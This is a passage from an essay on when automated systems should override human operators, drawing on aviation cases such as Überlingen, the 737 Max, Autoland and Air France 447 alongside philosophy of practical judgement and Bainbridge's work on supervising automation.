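John McDowell's 1979 essay *Virtue and Reason* explains why adding exceptions to the rules as they turn up is not enough. McDowell argues that however subtle the rules were, cases would still arise in which applying them mechanically was plainly wrong. In his view, a good person sees what a situation calls for, and no set of rules can replace that ability. The essay criticises a theory of human reasoning and does not discuss machines.

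Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied the idea to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argue that if moral judgement can't be reduced to rules, a machine that follows rules can't reproduce it. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue similarly that the people who supervise machines can appreciate situations in ways that nobody can codify. If anybody could, they add, developers would probably have built this ability into the machines already.

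Wood and Rebera use the example of the "naked soldier", an old problem in the ethics of war. A soldier has an enemy in his sights who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The enemy is a legitimate target, but seeing him like this can make the soldier wonder whether he should shoot. Wood and Rebera leave open whether killing him would be wrong. They are concerned that a targeting system could correctly identify him as a combatant without recognising that there was anything else to consider.

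The example shows a real danger, but the system's design may be the cause. A system built only to answer "is this an enemy combatant?" will ignore the bathing because its designers did not include it as a factor. A human clerk answering the same question from a form would ignore it too.

McDowell's claim also concerns the whole of human life, while a machine usually has a much narrower task. We might be able to specify when a drone may cross a geofence even if nobody can write down how to be a good person. But for many decisions, such as those the Qantas crew faced after their engine broke apart, nobody could have written a full list of exceptions.

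### Learning what nobody can write down

The claim that a machine needs a list is true of the software in the aircraft examples, but not of learned systems. A machine can sometimes learn a skill from examples even when people can't write it down as rules. Nobody has managed to write rules that distinguish cats from dogs in every photograph, yet software trained on labelled photographs does it very well.

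Aristotle and McDowell were discussing rules that people could state in advance and then apply. What a trained system has learned is not codified in that sense, because it consists of millions or billions of numbers that the developers did not choose one by one and cannot read as rules. A defender of the argument could reply that it is codified because the system is a program, but that changes the meaning of "codified". A complete description of a pilot's brain might also be a very long list of numbers, and it would not be a set of rules in the original sense either.

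Wood and Rebera know that learned systems work this way, and their paper is mainly about such systems. They object that developers can't train a targeting system on every factor that might affect a decision to kill. That is true, but nobody trains soldiers on every factor either. A soldier who lowers his rifle when he sees an enemy bathing has probably never had a lesson about that situation. Soldiers and machines should be compared on how well they apply what they have learned to new cases. Wood and Rebera assert that people do this better, but they present no tests of that claim.

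*Seven Elements of Phronesis* (Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues, 2023) gives a more detailed account of what machines might lack. It divides phronesis, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, into seven elements of human judgement, including emotion, intuition and "not-knowing", and concludes that most of them do not transfer to machines. Not-knowing means staying alert to what one may have missed, as when an emergency nurse remembers that a routine-looking patient may have something serious. Koutsikouri and colleagues think machines can't do this because they depend on known data and can't change their ultimate goals. But the nurse still has the same goal, helping the patient, when she notices that her information may be incomplete. Software can also estimate its own uncertainty, though often badly, so humans and machines may differ here only in degree.

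Recent studies of language models give mixed evidence about their judgement. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice on 50 dilemmas from the model GPT-4o and from the philosopher who writes the New York Times's ethics column. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. This shows that the model could write advice that people found wise, but it does not show that the advice was right.

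In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, published the same year, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that most of the models they tested, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas. Rewording the question could therefore reverse a model's advice about the same situation. The models also favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, which would be a fault in a system that has to detect when the usual course is wrong. Newer models have replaced those in both studies and may behave differently.

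Written dilemmas are also an odd test of the ability that McDowell and the others have in mind. A researcher who writes "the enemy soldier is bathing" has already picked out the detail that matters. The targeting system would have to pick it out from hundreds of irrelevant details in a video.

A driverless car has to work out for itself which features of a situation matter. American drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about twenty cases of Waymo's driverless cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Some came after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it, and the company recalled the software in December. Going round a stopped vehicle is often sensible, and perhaps the cars had learned that too broadly. The cases show that a system with an excellent crash record, such as Waymo's, can still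 misjudge an exception that every learner driver is taught. They don't show that the cars were worse than people, because human drivers commit the same offence.

Developers can check explicit principles with a proof, but such principles cover only what somebody thought of. A learned system may respond to things nobody listed, but Dennis and Fisher say that current methods may be unable to formally verify one. They suggest software that learns people's values from examples and then stores them as explicit rules. The system could recheck those rules against standard scenarios and raise an alert if they had drifted. This would catch some bad lessons, but turning what the system learned into rules might make it less sensitive to things nobody listed.

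### Being right for the wrong reason

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that a machine can't act for moral reasons, an objection that would remain even if machines made perfect decisions. A machine might hold fire when it should, but not because killing the man would be wrong.

Purves and his co-authors support this by imagining a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. He obeys every order and kills only legitimate targets, so his conduct is the same as a good soldier's. Most people would still be disturbed by an army that knowingly sent him to fight. They suggest that if reasons matter in his case, reasons should matter for a machine too.

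The comparison is weaker than it looks because the racist has a terrible reason for what he does, while a machine feels no hatred. A machine is more like a soldier who feels nothing and follows his orders correctly. Some people would object to him too, but probably much less strongly. People also object to both men partly because they worry about what each might do when nobody is watching or an order is unclear.

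That worry applies to machines. Suppose a failing drone crosses the geofence because its outdated map doesn't show the boundary. It comes down on empty land, and nobody is hurt. It has done the right thing by luck, and next time the missing boundary might surround an airport. People at risk from the drone have good reason to care whether it crossed because there were people inside the boundary and empty land outside it.

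Engineers can test whether a drone crossed a geofence to avoid people without deciding whether a machine can have moral reasons. They can run the same emergency with the people moved inside the geofence and the empty land outside it. If the drone still crosses, it was responding to something other than where the people were. If its choice changes whenever the people move, across many different simulated places, it is responding to the right facts. Software with explicit principles makes this easier to test, because engineers can also look up which principle determined the drone's choice.

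If the drone passed every test, it is hard to see what complaint people at risk in an emergency landing would still have. They want the drone to miss them, and as with the unfeeling captain discussed earlier, a more caring decision-maker would not make them any safer. Wood and Rebera say that machines do not decide or choose anything, but only execute processes. If so, the moral reasons might lie with the designers, who ranked people above the geofence because they cared about people.

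Deliberate killing is different because the person targeted may be owed more than a correct decision. The bathing soldier might reasonably want a human being to have looked at him and recognised what killing him would mean. An airline passenger doesn't have this possible claim, because nobody in the cockpit is deciding whether the passenger deserves to live. Even the soldier's claim is uncertain, since artillery crews routinely kill people they never see, and a machine that spared more of the people who should be spared would not obviously treat its victims worse.

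### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Defenders of human judgement often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at a missile-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, the satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov was supposed to report an attack to his superiors, but he told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

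A machine that followed the procedure would have passed on the warning. That might not have started a war, because Soviet leaders would still have had to decide how to respond, but they would have had only minutes to make that decision.

Petrov later explained that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. These are good reasons, and none of them is beyond words. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. After an alarm, the probability of a real attack would be

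$$\frac{0.00001}{0.00001 + 0.001} \approx 1\%.$$

If only one attack in twenty would begin with so few missiles, while every false alarm looked like this one, the probability of a real attack falls to about 0.05 per cent. A machine could easily do this calculation, but the numbers are invented, and nobody could have given Petrov reliable ones. The machine's designers would also have had to foresee that the size of an attack was evidence about the warning system. Petrov's decision may therefore be easy to codify now, even if no rules written beforehand would have included it.

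Petrov's decision, like the Hudson and Qantas flights, is one good departure from the rules and doesn't show how often departures are good. American systems also gave false warnings of Soviet attacks in 1979 and 1980, because of a training tape and a faulty computer chip. Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so an officer who automatically dismissed them all would have been right every time. Petrov's choice alone therefore can't show whether he used good judgement or would have disbelieved any warning. By his own account, he wasn't certain at the time.

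### What a machine would have to show

A machine with permission to break rules can make two mistakes. It can obey when it should depart, and it can depart when it should obey. Let $p$ be the share of cases that are justified exceptions, $s$ the share of those exceptions that the machine recognises, and $f$ the share of ordinary cases in which it departs without good reason. If a missed exception does $k$ times as much harm as a needless departure, letting the machine depart reduces harm only when

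$$s\,p\,k > f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose one case in 10,000 is an exception to the rules and the machine detects 90 per cent of these exceptions. If missing an exception is as harmful as departing from the rules needlessly, the machine will do less harm than one that always follows the rules only if it departs needlessly in fewer than about one in 11,000 ordinary cases. If missing an exception is a hundred times worse, the limit rises to about one in 110.

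Developers could test for error rates like these. By the formula used earlier for crash records, about 33,000 ordinary cases without a needless departure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of such departures was below one in 11,000. At the same confidence level, only 29 staged exceptions without a miss would show that the machine recognises at least 90 per cent of exceptions of that kind. But if the developers choose the exceptions, the machine may recognise the kinds they thought of and miss others. Independent examiners should therefore write the scenarios and keep them secret until the test, although they too will fail to think of some exceptions.

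This suggests that a decision that may require breaking rules should be automated only if one of two conditions is met. Either the expected harm from missing justified exceptions must be low enough for the machine to follow the rules every time, or tests must have shown that the machine recognises those exceptions and rarely breaks the rules without justification.

A nuclear warning centre fails both parts. Missing an exception could kill millions of people, and there are no real attacks on which to test whether a machine designed to doubt warnings would accept a true one. The case of the naked soldier raises another problem, because examiners can't grade a machine on recognising an exception when people disagree about whether it is one.

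A go-around assistant has a better chance of handling exceptions, because its designers can list many of the reasons to land from an unstable approach, such as low fuel, a storm in the climb path or too little thrust to climb. They could have the machine order a go-around only when none of these is present, and otherwise leave the decision to the crew. The machine must then detect which cases to leave to them. Sensors can measure fuel and thrust, but the machine might mistake an emergency that nobody listed for an ordinary approach.

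Pilots have not passed such a test either, and nobody knows how many of their landings from unstable approaches were justified exceptions. A regulator could compare a crew with a machine by putting both through the same simulated approaches, including some where landing is the safer choice, and counting each one's mistaken landings and mistaken go-arounds.

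## Who has the last word when pilot and machine disagree

After counting the mistakes that a crew and a machine make on the same simulated approaches, a regulator still has to decide what happens when the two disagree on a real approach. The one with final authority is the one whose decision is then carried out.

The pilot or machine that normally flies the aircraft does not always have final authority. In the cruise, an autopilot does nearly all the flying, but the pilots can disconnect it at any moment, so they have final authority. When a pilot flies an Airbus by hand and pulls the sidestick fully back, the flight computers prevent the wing from stalling, so at that limit they have final authority.

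An American captain has legal authority under section 91.3 but may still be unable to make the aircraft respond. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, describe three grades of control over something such as a movable tail surface. Access lets a pilot or a computer use the surface, pre-emptability lets either take it from the other, and a control guarantee lets whoever has it keep it. Only a control guarantee secures the last word. If both sides have pre-emptability, they can keep taking the surface from each other indefinitely, which Tessier and Dehais warn can be dangerous.

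### Why the pilot usually has it

Designers cannot foresee every situation, and an algorithm can do only what they designed it to do. In a situation they did not foresee, the pilot's veto may be the only way to stop the machine.

The other reason is responsibility, which ICAO's guidance ties to authority. A regulator who gives a machine final authority over a manoeuvre must therefore also relieve the captain of responsibility for it.

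Machine failures in unforeseen situations do not by themselves justify giving pilots the last word, because pilots can also overrule a machine that is right. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions about whether to land or go around, the machine is wrong 10 times and the pilots are wrong 50 times, including 5 times when both are wrong. They disagree 50 times, and the machine is right in 45 of those cases. If the pilots always have the last word, 50 decisions are wrong, compared with 10 if the machine does.

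The crew should still have the last word if the 5 errors that only the machine makes do more than nine times as much harm, on average, as the 45 that only the crew makes. This is plausible because the machine's errors may fall in the unusual emergencies where a wrong choice kills everyone, while many of the crew's may be landings that end safely anyway. A crew could also do better than either policy by deferring to the machine unless it had a definite reason to object, such as an instrument that was plainly wrong.

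### When a veto is useless or dangerous

A veto is useless to a pilot who is unconscious or has no time to use it. According to The Air Current, an aviation news publication, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure in October 1999 and flew on for nearly four hours with nobody answering the radio. It crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. In June 2023 the pilot of a Cessna Citation stopped answering controllers soon after climbing through 26,600 feet. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the aircraft followed its planned route, passed over its destination and kept going. It crashed in Virginia, killing all four people on board.

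If an autopilot disconnects whenever a pilot moves the controls, a pilot having a seizure can disconnect it by accident. On 17 February 2024 the captain of an airliner over northern Spain left the cockpit for the toilet, and 36 seconds later the co-pilot began to have a seizure. Centrum.cz's *Jeden pilot šel na WC, druhý zkolaboval*, a Czech article on the Spanish investigation, reports that the co-pilot switched off a flight-control computer and pushed a rudder pedal with a force equal to the weight of about 50 kilograms. The autopilot corrected the roll and flew the plane, with 205 people on board, for about ten minutes until the captain got back into the cockpit. The investigators also looked at three similar events. In two of them, such movements had disconnected the autopilot, both times with a colleague in the next seat.

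A disoriented pilot poses a different problem, being awake, confident and likely to use the veto wrongly. Tessier and Dehais add that the disagreement itself can impair people. In flight simulators, operators in conflict with the automation gave it almost all their attention and missed alarms. Psychologists call this attentional tunnelling, and according to a BEA report they cite, it is responsible for more than 40 per cent of casualties in light-aircraft crashes. An emergency is therefore a bad time to work out whether the pilot or the machine should prevail.

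Of these problems, only intent to harm calls for a machine the pilot cannot switch off. On Germanwings 9525, a system that refused to descend into mountains would have been useless if the co-pilot could have cancelled it. But a system that nobody can cancel may also prevent a healthy crew from overriding a false alarm. The BEA's list of earlier cases and Germanwings together make about eight fatal events in 35 years, or something like one in 100 million flights at roughly 24 million jet flights a year. A system that caused crashes at that rate would save nobody on balance, even if it stopped every deliberate crash. By the $3/r$ formula, its makers would need some 300 million flights without such a crash to show that its crash rate was lower.

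### Two instructions over Überlingen

At Überlingen in 2002, a crew had less than a minute to choose between conflicting instructions from an air traffic controller and from their traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS. Both aircraft had TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. When two are about to collide, it gives the crews coordinated instructions, one to climb and the other to descend. In 2002, the pilots had to fly these manoeuvres themselves.

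On the night of 1 July, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev with 69 people on board and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. A Swiss controller, alone and covering two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev crew to climb and the 757 crew to descend.

The 757 crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev's cockpit, according to the timeline from BFU, the German accident investigator, one pilot said, "It says 'climb'", and another replied, "He is guiding us down." The Tupolev kept descending. Eight seconds before the collision, its crew received another TCAS command, to increase the climb. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board the two planes (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

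The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. If both crews had followed the same one, they would probably have avoided the collision. The controller had not told the 757 to change height, and if it had stayed at 36,000 feet, the descending Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart.

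The crews had no common rule for what to do when TCAS and a controller disagreed. According to Albright (2012), a pilot who writes about flight safety, US regulations already required pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, while ICAO's international rules did not address the question. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports BFU's finding that ICAO's procedures were ambiguous, and that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. The same problem had arisen seventeen months earlier, when two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with TCAS.

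In 2003 ICAO made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. TCAS was the better choice because it updates about once a second and coordinates both aircraft, whereas a controller may be busy or mistaken about where the traffic is. Even so, in June 2011 a Germanwings A319 and a business jet passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally over Switzerland. According to a news summary of the Swiss report, reposted on a pilots' forum by Squawk7777 (2013), one crew followed TCAS at first but then obeyed the controller. Airbus has since developed an autopilot mode that flies the TCAS manoeuvre itself unless the pilots disconnect it.

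### The 737 Max

The pilots of the two Boeing 737 Max aircraft that crashed could override the software each time it acted, but only for a few seconds.

The 737 Max had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. When the wing seemed to be meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two vanes that measured this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

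On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that vane read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain raised it with a switch on his control column, and five seconds after he released the switch MCAS pushed again. MCAS kept repeating the command, and the captain corrected it more than twenty times while dealing with other alarms. Soon after he handed over to the first officer, the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Tessier and Dehais warn about this situation, in which pilot and machine can each keep taking the same control from the other.

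Pilots could also cut power to the tail motor with two switches. The previous evening, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, so a crew had to recognise the problem from its effects.

Boeing told airlines about MCAS, the software that could automatically push the 737 MAX's nose down, after the first crash. In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the switches that cut power to the motor MCAS used to move the tail stabilizer, but at high speed they couldn't move it by hand. They apparently restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. Crews need to be able to control the aircraft after they turn off the automation, so telling them how to turn it off is not enough.

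*Rights and Wrongs* (2019), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, repeats a press report that neither airline had bought optional safety features for which Boeing charged extra. One was a light that showed when the two vanes disagreed. It might have helped the crews diagnose the fault, but it would not have stopped MCAS. Boeing later redesigned the software to address the cause. MCAS now compares the readings from both vanes, switches itself off if they differ too much, and acts only once for each high reading. The pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

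### Limits a pilot can or cannot exceed

The IHRB commentary contrasts Boeing's reliance on the pilot with Airbus's focus on getting the technology right. This fairly describes how the two companies treat flight limits, although Boeing also built MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input.

In normal operation, an Airbus A320's computers keep the aircraft from stalling, from banking beyond 67 degrees and from pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, whatever the pilot does with the sidestick. On a Boeing 777, the controls become heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it.

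Supporters of Boeing's approach can point to a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet towards the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out at around five times the force of gravity, which damaged the tail but saved everyone on board. A limit of 2.5 times the force of gravity might have left them too little height to recover. But the dive began when the aircraft rolled over in cloud and the crew lost track of which way up they were, and a limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

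The Airbus limits let a pilot react at once without judging how near the stall is. The captain of Flight 1549 had this protection as he glided towards the Hudson. But US investigators found that the same software had also weakened his last attempts to raise the nose, so the aircraft hit the water harder than it might have. Pilots ordinarily want to avoid a stall, but the designers had probably not considered whether a pilot landing on a river should be able to give up a little of the safety margin for a gentler impact.

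Firm limits depend on accurate sensors. In November 2014, two of the three angle vanes on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the same position after take-off from Bilbao. The computers accepted the two matching readings, rejected the correct one and pushed the nose down. Pulling the stick fully back could not hold the height, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew, with advice from engineers on the ground, shut off part of the air-data system, which also disabled the protection. Backups help only if they don't fail together, as Butler and Finelli found with duplicate software. The crew could rescue the flight because the designers had left them a way to remove the limit, which gave them a kind of final authority, though it was slow to use.

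### The ground-collision system

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision system in 2014. Fighter pilots sometimes lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target until it is too late to climb. They also sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns, and a spoken warning cannot help them then.

The engineers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid impeding the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. They put not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions because pilots fly low and steeply on purpose, and would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them.

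The system therefore waits until an escape is about to become impossible, then rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. It times this by continually predicting where the aircraft would go if it began an escape now and comparing that path with a stored map of the terrain. An attentive pilot would already have pulled up by that point, so the system seldom acts against a pilot's considered decision. A conscious pilot can still override it.

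In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived steeply at supersonic speed. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive as he regained consciousness. By the early 2020s the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had credited the system with saving about a dozen pilots. That count is not a success rate, because it leaves out needless activations and crashes the system failed to prevent. But in a case like the student's, the pilot would almost certainly have crashed without the system.

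### Two conscious pilots and an automatic landing

Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, designed its Autoland system for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start by itself, for instance after a loss of cabin pressure. It picks an airport, flies there, lands and stops the engines.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, chose an airport near Denver and announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. The pilots were fully conscious but let it continue.

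AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* reproduces a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, explaining the pilots' decision. The company said they were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft, and didn't know why the pressure had gone. It also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function". The pilots could have cancelled Autoland at any time by pressing the autopilot disconnect button, so they kept final authority while the machine did the flying. But they couldn't take back the radio alone and leave Autoland flying. One of them was heard saying that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. The tower controller treated the aircraft as one without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic.

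The decision is easy to defend, because pilots who have just lost cabin pressure may still pass out if a mask fails, and Autoland would then already be flying. But The Air Current reports that Garmin and the FAA certified the system on the assumption that the crew would be incapacitated, which let them accept lower reliability than for the automatic landing systems on airliners. A system that sometimes fails is far better than having no pilot, but it is not obviously better than two conscious pilots. The King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to pilot incapacitation, and does not mention that the system cannot go around if something blocks the runway. The operator relied on the captain's emergency authority to deviate from the rules.

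A reader commenting on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* complained that the system kept the unpressurised aircraft at about 18,000 feet for ten minutes while it crossed the mountains, although there was lower ground to the west. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is right, the route may have made sense for an unconscious crew, but less sense for one that could have chosen another.

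The FAA said it was investigating. US accident investigators said they were gathering information to decide whether to open a case, according to a news item reposted on the forum Aviazione Civile. Neither appears to have published a finding by October 2026. In AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), Garmin says the system performed as expected and the company is learning from the event.

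More than 2,500 aircraft now carry Autoland, but the King Air's activation is still the only one recorded in real-world use (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success in one attempt is weak evidence. At 95 per cent confidence, it rules out only a system that fails more than 19 times in 20. The case for trusting Autoland therefore rests on Garmin's test flights.

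### When the machine should prevail

These cases suggest five conditions for letting a machine prevail over a pilot.

The machine should have the last word only when there is too little time for a human to decide, or no human is fit to. Otherwise, letting the pilot overrule it does little harm and may catch a fault. People must also agree on the goal, because a machine's speed doesn't help when the dispute is about what to aim for. A false activation must do little harm. The machine's inputs must not depend on one sensor, or on several that can fail together. The crew must know that the system exists, how it behaves and whether its instructions take priority.

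| Condition | TCAS at Überlingen | MCAS on the 737 Max | F-16 ground-collision system | Autoland in the King Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time for a human | Yes: 36 seconds from the first command to the collision | No | Yes | No, while the pilots stayed conscious |
| Undisputed goal | Yes | Yes in a real stall, but there was none | Yes | Landing safely, yes; where to land, less clearly |
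| Cheap false activation | Usually: a short climb or descent | No: repeated dives close to the ground | Usually: a few seconds of hard climbing | Fairly: a diversion and a closed airport |
| Inputs not dependent on one sensor | Partly: each set relies on the height the other aircraft reports | No | Mostly, though it relies on one stored map | Unclear: low cabin pressure was enough to start it |
| Crew knows the system | Knew it, but had no clear rule on priority | No before the first crash, partly before the second | Yes | Knew it existed, but the manual left out important limits |

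MCAS failed nearly every test. TCAS clearly failed only the last one, which ICAO could fix by writing a rule. The King Air case did not meet the condition about time, so it was right that the machine did not have the last word.

The conditions on false activations and on sensors can partly make up for each other. The total harm from false activations is roughly how often they happen multiplied by how much harm each one does, so a designer who can't add sensors may still be able to make each one milder. If MCAS had acted once and then stopped, the faulty vane might have frightened the crews instead of causing two crashes. Autoland has a similar safeguard, which gives the crew about two minutes to cancel an automatic activation before it takes control. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from the international federation of air traffic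 controllers (IFATCA), reports that Autoland activated twice on a Cirrus jet near Austin in 2024 after something struck the aircraft. Each activation lasted ten seconds, and the pilot landed normally.

Controllers as well as crews need to know what path an aircraft will take in an automatic emergency descent, because controllers have to clear the traffic below it. IFATCA complains that manufacturers have no international standard to follow for these descents. When cabin pressure fails, some Dassault jets begin the descent with a 90-degree left turn. An Airbus A350 whose crew doesn't react within 15 seconds descends either straight ahead or about three nautical miles to the right of its route.

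An automatic go-around system that a conscious crew could not overrule would be unacceptable because false activations could do too much harm. Go-arounds carry their own risks, and an unnecessary one when fuel is low could be more dangerous than the landing it replaced. The crew also usually has 20 seconds or more to object. The crew should therefore have the final say on a go-around for as long as they are fit to fly, and the airline should write this into its procedures so that it is settled before the approach.

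## Whether a supervising human makes automation acceptable

A crew that has the final say on a go-around still has to notice when the machine is wrong and overrule it in time. Many people think automation is acceptable as long as it runs under supervision, meaning that a human watches the machine and may intervene. European law relies on the same idea. As Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. (Separate aviation law covers most aircraft systems.)

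### How often the supervisor must succeed

Suppose that a machine makes a fatal error on one flight in 10,000 if nobody corrects it, and a human crew does so on one in 50,000. These invented rates are far worse than those of real airlines. Over 10 million flights, the machine would make 1,000 such errors and the crew 200. Supervised automation is as safe as the crew only if the supervisor catches at least 800 of the machine's 1,000 errors, or 80 per cent. In general, if the machine fails at rate $m$ and the human at a lower rate $h$, the supervisor must catch at least

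$$1 - \frac{h}{m}$$

of the machine's failures.

To catch a failure, the supervisor has to notice it, work out what to do, and do it in time. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the supervisor catches only 73 per cent of failures. For the supervisor to catch 80 per cent, each step has to succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

Supervisors can also do harm by intervening when the machine is right. If mistaken interventions cause one crash in 100,000 flights, they add 100 crashes over the 10 million flights, and the supervisor now has to catch 900 of the machine's 1,000 errors. Supervisors would also get almost no practice from real failures, because a pilot who flies 500 times a year would see one about every 20 years.

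### Bainbridge's objection

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives the classic reasons for doubting that supervisors can do this job. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some of her examples from aircraft.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The operators then have to handle the hardest cases and also watch the machine do everything else.

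Human supervisors get less practice at the task they may have to take over. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has spent years watching a machine may have slipped back towards the beginner's level. If the plant behaves oddly after they take over, they can't easily tell whether it has a fault or they have misjudged the controls. Their knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge mentions a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

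Operators who aren't running the plant also know less about its current state. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to take over immediately has no time for that and must decide with very little information.

Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can monitor the display for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't work either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

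A computer can decide faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can check each step of its decisions in real time. Bainbridge calls such checking an "impossible task". But a supervisor doesn't always need to check the steps. A pilot can see that an aircraft is about to touch down halfway along the runway without repeating the computer's calculation. Bainbridge accepts that people can judge whether a decision looks acceptable overall, though this is harder if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

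She also suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in simulators. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. Where a failure leaves only seconds to respond, she wants a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says the plant should not be built. Operators of the systems that fail least often may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, warn that training and procedures can add to the problem they are meant to solve.

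None of this shows how often supervisors fail. Bainbridge explains why they may catch only a low share of failures, but whether they catch less than 80 per cent in a particular job has to be measured.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 is the accident people most often cite in support of Bainbridge. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable readings.

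The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned a stall. The airspeed readings were correct again within about a minute. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he didn't work out what was wrong either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

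Holding a normal nose angle and engine power would have kept the aircraft flying safely. BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand or dealing with unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. They therefore had to take over from the machine in a difficult situation they had never practised, with very little time to understand it.

The crew knew at once that the autopilot had stopped, because it disconnected with a warning, as Bainbridge recommends. But they struggled to work out what to do next, and the aircraft's design made this harder. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the readings they used to detect a stall, and the stall warning stopped. It came back when a pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to set it off.

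Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and landed safely. The accident therefore shows only that a trained crew can fail to cope when they have to take over from automation, not how often this happens.

### Which skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator to study how years of automation had affected their flying. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours and flew with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out each pilot's requests but, on the researchers' instructions, offered no advice and pointed out no problems.

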